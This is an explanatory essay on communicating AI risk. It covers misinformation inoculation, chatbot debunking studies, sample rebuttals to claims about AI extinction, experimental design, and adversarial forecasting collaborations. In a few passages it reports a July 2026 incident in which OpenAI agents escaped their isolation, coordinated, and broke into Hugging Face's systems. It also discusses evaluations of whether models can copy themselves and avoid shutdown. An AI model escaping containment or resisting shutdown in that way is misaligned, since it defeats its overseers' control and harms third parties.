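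Inoculation means warning people of a misleading argument and refuting it before they meet it. In the largest recent test, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, who had played games or watched videos about manipulation before judging news items. They concluded that the training helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of everything.

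Earlier studies often reported only how many false items people caught, which cannot separate better judgment from general distrust. Signal detection theory, which came out of research on radar operators, separates them with a score for discrimination:

d′ = z(share of false items called false) − z(share of true items called false)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose that before training, people label 60 per cent of false items and 30 per cent of true items as false. Their score is 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. If those shares rise to 70 and 40 per cent after training, the score is still 0.78, because people are catching more falsehoods only by being more suspicious of all items. If they catch 70 per cent of the false items and still reject only 30 per cent of the true ones, the score rises to 1.05 and the training has worked.

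The evidence is less secure than the number of experiments suggests. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford recounts that Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed a smaller set of inoculation studies in 2023 and found that inoculation made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. A second group collected its own data the next year and found the same. Simchon and colleagues used only experiments from their own research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't help. Stafford still moved some way towards believing that inoculation works.

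Other researchers pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found no improvement in discrimination from several kinds of advance training, including inoculation. The results also seem weaker in ordinary use. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that people who can name a manipulative technique in a test may not notice it while scrolling. A widely cited 2023 meta-analysis doesn't settle the disagreement, because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, report serious problems with its methods.

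The danger of creating general distrust is particularly serious for AI risk. A teacher could warn students that campaigners shorten survey questions and that companies have reasons to exaggerate or understate risks. Students will judge both sides better if they learn from this to look up the full wording of a survey question. But if they conclude that every survey is rigged and every expert can be bought, they will reject accurate statements along with false ones and be easier to convince that the whole subject is a hoax.

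### Correcting a belief people already hold

Conversations with a chatbot provide striking evidence that people can give up an entrenched belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 out of 100 to about 64, so most participants became less certain without giving up the belief.

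The paper has since needed a correction. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team told the journal Science it had not applied its rules for screening participants consistently. The researchers say their findings held up when they reanalysed the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues released the corrected data in September 2026. It includes 2,044 people with complete measurements before and after the conversation, compared with the 2,190 participants given in the original abstract, and still shows a reduction of about 20 per cent.

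Several later experiments point the same way, but members of the original team ran many of them:

| Experiment | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025 | 955 | The chatbot also works when people think it is human |
| *Just the facts* | 1,297 | The effect survives most of the changes to the conversation across eight versions |
| Rabb, Levontin and colleagues | 1,224 | Short conversations reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories |
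| Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026 | – | Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs despite people knowing that they are AI |

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) deserves extra weight because it comes from a separate team. Together with *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), it suggests that the arguments, rather than any special trust in machines, persuade people. *Just the facts* fits this explanation, as does the work of Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, whose participants held beliefs deeply rooted in religious and political identity.

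A human expert can copy the method by asking what convinced the other person and answering that reason. Someone who calls AI risk a hoax by executives who want publicity needs a different reply from someone who has read that the machines only predict text. A general statement of the evidence may not address either person's reason.

People who think the AI industry invented the danger have an obvious reason to distrust an AI company's chatbot about it. The chatbot would find it easier to address the hoax claim than the probability of extinction, because a hoax either happened or did not. If it tried to persuade people who believe the risk is 30 per cent that it is 10, it would only be replacing one unproven number with another.

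Researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have tried the method on events whose facts were still emerging, which is closer to the situation with AI. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to the chatbot, some read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, and a control group talked to the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers instructed the chatbot to admit when nobody yet knew enough to draw a conclusion. According to New Atlas, it could still counter the theories, so a correction can evidently admit gaps in the evidence and still work.

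New Atlas also reports signs that a conversation makes people less open to conspiracy theories about later events. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations reduced false beliefs without lastingly improving people's ability to spot new ones. Until researchers resolve this conflict, an expert should expect to answer each new claim separately.

### An answer to "AI extinction is a hoax"

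This claim is an accusation of lying, and evidence can count against it even though nobody knows how large the risk is. The answer below is not meant to establish a probability.

| What the expert writes | What it does |
|---|---|
| "In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI found out only when that company told it." | Fact |
| "That came nowhere near threatening humanity, but nobody made it up." | Admission of uncertainty, then fact |
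| "In an anonymous survey in late 2024, about half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power." | Fact |
| "Only about a tenth of those invited took part, so I can't tell you what share of all researchers would agree." | Admission of uncertainty |
| "Calling this a hoax means that these people don't believe what they say. That is a conspiracy theory unless somebody produces evidence, such as messages in which they laugh at their own warnings." | Technique: conspiracy theory |
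| "Some of them do work for companies that might gain from the attention. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false." | Technique: attacking motives instead of arguments |
| "They could be sincere and still be wrong, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the odds." | Admission of uncertainty |
| "If you have evidence that they are lying, publish it and I will say that you were right about them." | States what would change the expert's mind |

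The answer begins with an event rather than the word "hoax". Baum advises against replies of the form "X is false" because a distracted listener may remember only X. Schmid and Betsch did not find this effect, so the precaution may be unnecessary, but it has no downside. A list of famous signatories would be weaker evidence here than the anonymous survey, since someone who suspects a publicity campaign will see the list as part of it.

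On the radio, the expert could use just the survey or just the two sentences on the meaning of "hoax", since Schmid and Betsch's results suggest that one kind of rebuttal would work about as well as both. If the expert cites the survey, they should still mention its low response rate. Otherwise an opponent can raise it and make the expert look evasive.

A critic may reply that they did not mean "hoax" literally and only think the danger is exaggerated. The expert should accept this, because it turns an accusation of fraud into ordinary scepticism. They can then discuss which estimates the critic thinks are exaggerated and why.

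### An answer to "experts say there is a 10% chance we all die"

The person who says this is usually repeating a real figure without its qualifications. The expert has to restore them without suggesting that there is nothing to worry about.

| What the expert writes | What it does |
|---|---|
| "You are right that many AI researchers take this seriously, and the 10 per cent comes from a real survey." | Fact |
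| "But the survey asked about extinction or a 'similarly permanent and severe disempowerment', which could leave people alive." | Fact |
| "Ten per cent was the middle answer. About half of the respondents gave less, and about a quarter gave 25 per cent or more." | Fact |
| "'Experts say' makes it sound as though they all agreed on one number, and leaves out everybody who gave a different one." | Technique: selective evidence |
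| "Nine in ten of the people invited didn't take part, and changes in the wording can shift the answers a lot." | Admission of uncertainty |
| "Even a perfect survey would tell us what researchers think, and not what is going to happen." | Admission of uncertainty |
| "There is more agreement about what to do next: 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety." | Fact: a narrower claim |
| "You could say that the median researcher who answered saw a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power." | Offers an accurate replacement |

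The opening follows Baum's advice to affirm what people care about before giving them unwelcome information. Baum applies this to both sides of the dispute. One can praise computer scientists' achievements before asking them to consider superintelligence, or agree that extreme risks deserve attention before arguing that this one may be smaller than it looks. The praise has to be true, so an expert who thinks the survey is worthless should say so and leave out the first sentence.

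The replacement sentence matters most. A campaigner who learns only that the old line was wrong still needs something to say at the next meeting, and will probably use the old line again. The replacement is nearly as short and alarming, and an opponent who checks it against the survey will find it correct.

People who want to dismiss the risk could quote only the two admissions of uncertainty. The expert can make this harder by putting a fact and its limitation in the same sentence, as in "The middle answer was 10 per cent, but only a tenth of those invited replied." Leaving out the limitation would repeat the fault the expert is trying to correct.

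### Finding out whether an answer worked

Likes, applause and messages of thanks come mostly from people who already agreed. A vote before and after a debate, like the Munk audience's, lacks a comparison with people who did not hear the arguments. The experiments above provide that comparison by assigning participants at random. Hoes and Gilardi also randomly assigned participants to read headlines about existential risk, to test whether such talk distracts people.

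To test the reply to the hoax claim, a researcher could randomly assign volunteers to three groups. One group reads the claim, another reads the claim and the reply, and the control group reads about something unrelated. Comparing the control group with the group that read only the claim shows how much harm the claim does, and comparing the two groups that read the claim shows how much of that harm the reply prevents. Adding a fourth group that reads only the reply would also show whether the reply spreads doubt among people who had never seen the claim.

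The questions should cover separate things:

- **Knowledge:** What did the survey ask, and how did the answers vary?
- **Belief:** How likely does the participant think an AI catastrophe is?
- **Trust:** How far does the participant trust AI researchers to describe the risks honestly?
- **Policy:** Does the participant support a particular measure, such as outside testing of powerful models?

A single question about "concern" would mix these together. Većkalov and colleagues would have reported a great success if they had asked participants only what scientists think, and a failure if they had asked only about public action. Nobody knows the correct level of worry about AI, so neither a rise nor a fall in worry is a sign of success. A good answer to "experts say 10 per cent" should improve people's knowledge of the survey. If it also raises or lowers their estimate of the danger, the researcher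 should report the change without calling it progress.

Researchers can also use knowledge questions to check for general distrust, by mixing true and false statements from both sides, such as "most AI researchers consider extinction certain" and "some leading AI researchers consider extinction a serious possibility". If people who read the reply reject more of the false statements than before but the same number of true ones, they have become better at telling true statements from false ones. If they now accept every frightening statement, the reply to the hoax claim has only made them credulous about claims of danger.

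A second measurement, weeks later, shows whether any effect lasted. Costello and colleagues went back to participants after ten days and again after two months. Researchers should ask everyone the same questions in the same form each time, because new wording can change people's answers even when their views haven't changed. They also need to check whether the people who dropped out differed between groups. If the reply annoyed sceptics so much that they ignored the second questionnaire, the remaining answers would make the reply look more persuasive than it was.

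Small studies cannot detect the effects that are realistic here. Suppose that 50 per cent of the control group support outside testing, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 55 per cent among people who read the answer. The conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance gives the number 1.96 in the formula below. Researchers usually also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, called 80 per cent power, which gives 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is

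n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

A slightly more exact formula gives 1,565, so the researcher should plan for about 1,570 people per group, or 4,710 for three groups. If 30 per cent drop out before the second measurement, each group must start with about 2,240. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of 5 takes about four times as many people, or about 6,260 per group before allowing for dropout.

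A rise from 50 to 55 per cent is a sensible target because it is about a tenth of a standard deviation, the same size as the largest change in personal belief that the 97 per cent message produced. The message's effect on support for public action was only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small with the same power would take about 39,000 people per group. Većkalov and colleagues had about 3,500, so their experiment rules out a large effect on policy support but not a tiny one.

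### What a shift in the polls can tell

Campaigners often cite polls as evidence that they are persuading the public. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, but the poll covered only people who voted. Even if the same question had produced a lower figure a year earlier, nobody could attribute the rise to a particular argument.

Too much else had happened to tell why someone became more hostile to AI that autumn. Voters had just lived through the quarrel over Coxon's warning and a heavy advertising campaign, and many were angry about their electricity bills. A safety researcher might have persuaded them, or they might have been reacting to those bills.

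Even if no one has changed their mind, two polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people each can easily differ by chance by up to about 4.4 points when opinion is evenly split. Different wording can shift the results much more, so a poll on whether AI does "more harm than good" is not comparable with earlier polls on whether people were "worried about AI".

An experiment with a control group can cope with the news, because both groups live through it. Suppose that support for outside testing rises from 50 to 58 per cent over a month among people who read an expert's answer, and from 50 to 55 per cent among people who did not. The effect of the answer is then

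(58 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 3 points

Polling only the first group would have made the answer appear responsible for all eight points. Even the three-point effect was measured only in that month, and an argument that works just after a frightening incident may have less effect in a quiet month. A researcher who wants to recommend the answer for general use should repeat the experiment when AI is not in the news.

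## Agreeing on a test when none exists

An expert can correct every misleading claim about AI risk and still disagree with a well-informed opponent who puts the chance of catastrophe a hundred times lower. No experiment available today could show which of them is right. But they may be able to find a crux, a smaller question whose answer would change at least one of their views on the main issue, and agree beforehand on how to answer it.

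### Turning a quarrel into a crux

The two sides first need to find out what they disagree about. Each restates the other's argument and revises the restatement until the other accepts it. A sceptic told "you think machines will never be very intelligent" may reply that they expect extremely intelligent machines but doubt that these would harm anyone. The two can then stop arguing about intelligence and look for evidence about what goals machines pursue.

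Next they need an event that both would recognise if it happened. "AI gets out of control" is too vague, because they would argue over whether it had happened. "An AI system copies itself to another organisation's computers and is still running a week after its developer tries to shut it down" is much better, though they would still have to decide whether a staged test counts.

The two sides also have to set a deadline and choose a judge. Without a deadline, a worried person can always say that the event is still coming. Both sides must trust the judge to report the result even if it embarrasses one of them, and they should agree on who takes over if the judge is unavailable. The organisers of a 2023 project named ARC Evals, or any project with similar objectives, as their judge. ARC Evals soon became METR, but the wording allowed for a successor, so nobody had to argue about whether the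 question was still valid.

Finally, each says how far they would move. Let U be the catastrophe and C the crux event. A consistent person's estimates satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U, if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U, if C does not happen)

Anyone who states P(U), P(C) and the estimate they would hold after C has therefore fixed the fourth number too. The equation also helps catch careless answers. Suppose a sceptic puts catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but sees a 20 per cent chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent. Multiplying the last two figures gives 0.2 per cent, already twice their original estimate, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. Someone at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of evidence that would take them to 1 per cent. A very confident sceptic will therefore always expect most cruxes to change their estimate very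 little.

### Eight weeks with an opponent

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, tried this with 22 participants. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to examine their disagreement using a method they agreed on beforehand. Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. (Louis Rosenberg, who wrote about AI denialism, is a different person.)

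Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts. These sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in a tournament the institute ran in 2022. The other eleven, whom the team called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The team began looking for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The team picked people because they disagreed, so their estimates don't show how opinion divides among experts in general.

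The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also met an opponent one to one by video, and each had to summarise the other's views. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more rigorous questions.

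| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The estimates are for an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This was defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below a trillion dollars a year. AI could permanently take power from a large and prosperous human population without meeting that definition, so these figures are not directly comparable with the answers to Grace's survey, which asked a different question.

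Most of the drop from 25 to 20 per cent probably had causes other than the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to react to AI after the release of GPT-4. Those three would presumably have changed their minds without the project.

The strongest crux was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude that the best AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". This question had two versions, and one or the other was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question ranked first for seven pairs.

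The median sceptic gave the event a 1 per cent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 per cent. The median concerned participant gave the event a 25 per cent chance, and their estimate of catastrophe would fall to about 23 per cent if it had not happened by 2030. Neither side thought the event likely, so most of the narrowing of the disagreement that the team expected came from concerned participants lowering their estimates when it did not happen.

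Even with this question, people who agree on what to look for can still disagree about whether finding it is good or bad news. One sceptic, whom the report calls James, objected that a model might only barely have all three abilities, that it need not harm anybody, and that a positive finding would make people strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants said a positive finding would make them *less* worried, because it would mean that the evaluators were doing their job in time.

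### Why they barely moved

Rosenberg and colleagues found decent evidence that the sceptics and the concerned participants had not simply misunderstood each other. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote. The researchers admit that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer than eight weeks.

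A better explanation is that the two groups were waiting for different evidence. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed that somebody had found a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25 per cent to 2 per cent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone develops technology capable of killing everybody, and whether an AI interferes in an election on its own initiative.

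Some popular topics of public debate turned out to be useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would change their estimate of extinction risk if the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five named alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this is mostly sensible, because respected peers would probably change their minds only if they had learned something new. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others, then for the reason Goldman gave about followers, their agreement is weak evidence.

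The groups also disagreed less about whether AI would go badly than about when. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

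These dates reflected two habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes sceptics as starting from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants as starting from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which habit is better.

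The team also gives a reason to doubt that any single test would be decisive. If one question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have a similar record. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, though many came away with a more detailed understanding of the problem. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most thought the work was harder than an ordinary project and the results were better. None of the 29 came from a collaboration that had collapsed before producing results, so the method probably works less well than the scholars suggest.

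### What "convergence" means

Two of the 2023 participants, under the names Blake and Yael, show how a crux can count as successful even if one possible result would widen the disagreement. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the evaluators found the three dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues still expect the question to narrow the gap, because both participants thought the evaluators were more likely not to find the abilities. They put the expected gap at 21.48 points, although weighting their published figures gives about 21.7.

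An invented example makes the difficulty clearer. A worried person puts catastrophe at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 0.2 per cent. They agree on a crux event, to which she gives a 40 per cent chance and he gives 5 per cent. If it happens, she will move to 35 per cent and he will move to 2. The equation above supplies their estimates if it doesn't happen:

Worried person: (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.35) ÷ 0.60 = 10 per cent

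Sceptic: (0.002 − 0.05 × 0.02) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105 per cent

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 points | 100 |
| The event happens | 35% | 2% | 33 points | 17.5 |
| The event does not happen | 10% | 0.105% | 9.9 points | 95 |

If the event happens, the difference between the two estimates grows by two thirds, but the ratio between them shrinks, because the sceptic multiplies his estimate by ten while the worried person less than doubles hers. One observer could then correctly report that the two are further apart than ever, and another that they have never been so close. If the event doesn't happen, the difference halves and the ratio barely changes.

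They also disagree about how much the test is likely to help. Weighting the two possible gaps by her 40 per cent probability of the event gives an expected gap of 19.1 points, almost no improvement, while using his 5 per cent gives about 11. Rosenberg and colleagues combine such forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Her odds are 0.667 and his are 0.053, so the mean is about 0.187, or a probability of 15.8 per cent, which gives an expected gap of 13.5 points.

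The two should therefore decide how to measure convergence before the result is known. The difference in percentage points suits someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, since the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. A ratio better shows how strongly the evidence moved each person, especially when the probabilities are low. Rosenberg and colleagues scored their cruxes on a logarithmic scale because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

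It may be more useful to ask whether the two would now support the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity, because both are far too high. If two experts put the risk at 2 and 35 per cent but favour the same safety law, a legislator has little reason to wait until they agree on a number.

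### How the forecasters have done so far

Forecasting panels offer another kind of test, because their members make dated predictions that anyone can check. The sceptics came from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions. By 2025, 38 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results with the forecasts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard test sets in competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

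| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it badly. If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each of the first four rows and multiply the results, the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. That would be overwhelming if the four results were independent. But all four scores rose as language models improved faster than expected, so the results should count as much closer to one surprise than to four.

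The experts also had no advantage outside AI, and across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was. The experts were further off, with a median forecast of $3.50 a kilogram when the actual figure was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

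The institute had hoped that short-term scores would show whose long-term warnings to trust. It found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of any existential risk. The superforecasters' record was the best reason to prefer their very low estimates of extinction risk, and that reason is now weaker for AI. But the results don't vindicate the worried participants either, because those who foresaw rapid progress did not consistently expect disaster.

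More of the questions will have answers in 2030. For one of them, participants predicted whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. Naming a single judge avoids a dispute over definitions, but participants then have to predict his judgement as well as the progress of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A forum post calls it a major flaw that respondents could not answer "none of these". Someone who expects even less progress than the slow scenario describes has to choose it anyway, so readers cannot tell how many of the people who chose that scenario believe it. This is a defect, and adding the missing option would have fixed it.

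### Rivals who agree about the next few years

In April 2025, two groups published influential and apparently opposite accounts of the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, of the "AI 2027" team, expected AI to transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that its effects would spread gradually, like those of electricity. That July, some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

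Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then brought the five together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. It sets out eleven points of agreement. They use "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What all five accept | What they dispute |
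|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How far a high score means that AI can do the job |
| Everyday tasks | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or much later |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029, and life would not be normal if companies deployed it within a decade | Whether it can come out of a laboratory or needs long experience of the real world |
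| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people need other defences as well | Whether those defences would hold against systems far more capable than people |
| Automated AI research | Rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to superintelligence or run into other obstacles |

They also agree that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need better protection. These policy agreements are arguably more useful to a government than a shared forecast, because they hold whichever of the two accounts is right.

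The shared forecasts, however, cannot show who is right. If both sides think there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will beat most current benchmarks by 2028, the ratio of their predictions is 1, and the outcome gives an onlooker no reason to believe one account over the other. Similarly, a sceptic could not refute "AI 2027" by pointing to a bungled flight booking in 2029, because the team behind it said that this would not surprise them.

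The two sides nearly agree on what their central disagreement is. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, presents the "AI 2027" side. It calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles, such as a shortage of real-world data, to prevent that loop from producing superintelligence. They concede in a note to the joint statement that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve superintelligence. A guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, discusses why a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find.

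That concession is the beginning of a crux. The five promised to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures in advance, but named none in the statement. One of the first readers to comment asked what evidence in the next two or three years would move each side most. The five could ask, for example, whether at some point before 2029 AI systems will do all the research at a leading company for six months, and if so, whether capabilities will then improve at least twice as fast as before. The second question is essential because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI had automated the research and still expect progress to stall. The five would have to choose the measure of capability now and avoid benchmarks that everyone expects AI to beat soon, since those will be useless for detecting an acceleration.

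The "AI 2027" team has published dates for its forecasts, so anyone can check in which direction and by how much they have moved. Most participants in the public dispute don't make this possible. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for strong AGI. In November they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033, and attributed the change to events and to improvements in their model.

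### Writing the terms of a bet

People who bet on a prediction have to write down exactly what would count as winning, and they have a reason to read the terms carefully. In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a reader, Vitor, that image generators would soon master compositionality, which here means arranging the parts of a picture correctly. OpenAI's new DALL-E 2 could not manage a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, as Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He expected slightly better language models to solve most such problems. Vitor called that naive. In the exchange Alexander reproduces in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Vitor wrote that truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete", or as hard as building a general intelligence, and asked for ideas on how to turn this into a bet.

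They settled on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. An AI model had to produce at least one accurate picture in ten attempts for three of the five prompts by 1 June 2025. Surge AI, a data company that tested models against these terms, says the stake was $3,000, while Alexander says it was $100.

The terms were clear by the standards of arguments about AI, but people still contested them for three years. Alexander prematurely declared victory within months. In December 2022, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) invited forecasts on whether a model would succeed in 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen of Surge AI. Forecasters gave this a 90 per cent chance, but it didn't happen.

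Chen's test of the image generation bet ran into ambiguous wording. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen reports that one prompt asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Most of the balls looked more orange than red, and nobody had defined red when the bet was made. Another prompt asked for a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. Chen's team had to decide whether the hat belonged on the cat or the man, and chose the cat.

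About two and a half years into the bet, an unofficial check, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, found that Google's model succeeded on four of the five prompts, failing only the one with the raven. Alexander claimed victory again in 2025. This time even Gary Marcus accepted the specifics, but in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* he objected to the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality.

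Marcus has a point, and a little arithmetic supports it. Suppose that a model gets each picture right only one time in five. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

With that chance on each prompt, a model that usually fails would still pass three or more of the five, and so win the bet, about 99 per cent of the time. Alexander fairly won a bet about whether AI could sometimes draw these pictures, but the terms did not test whether it could draw them reliably. If Vitor had insisted on eight successes in ten, the bet would have come closer to testing what he doubted.

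Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about the state of AI at the end of 2027. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten describes it as requiring a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. If that summary is fair, calibre will be far harder to judge than the colour of a basketball. The bettors cannot wait for the awards, because a prize committee may refuse to consider a machine's work, and critics disagree even about books written by people. The bettors would do better to name the judges now and have them read the machine's work alongside human work without knowing which is which.

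Neither bet is about catastrophe. Somebody could lose both and consistently keep the same estimate of extinction, because whether a machine can write a good screenplay doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Someone who bet directly on extinction and won could never collect, so the sceptic usually pays first and is repaid later if people survive. At 3 per cent interest, $100 grows to about $134 in ten years, so a sceptic who sees almost no risk should want at least that much back. A worried person who sees a 20 per cent chance that nobody will be left to repay could offer up to $168. They could agree on $150, but the result looks very much like an ordinary loan, and the sceptic also has to trust the borrower.

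### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

An incident may supply evidence before the date that disputants have chosen for a test. The most important candidate so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an outside group, published its own investigation in August, so nobody had to take OpenAI's word that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and attacked another company. Anyone who still calls the incident a publicity stunt has to explain why independent investigators would confirm it.

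The investigation could establish what happened, but not how worried people should be about it. A worried reader can point out that the agents got past their isolation and worked together, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. A sceptic can accept all of this and answer, just as accurately, that faulty isolation is a familiar security problem, that engineers know how to strengthen it, and that the attack came nowhere near threatening humanity.

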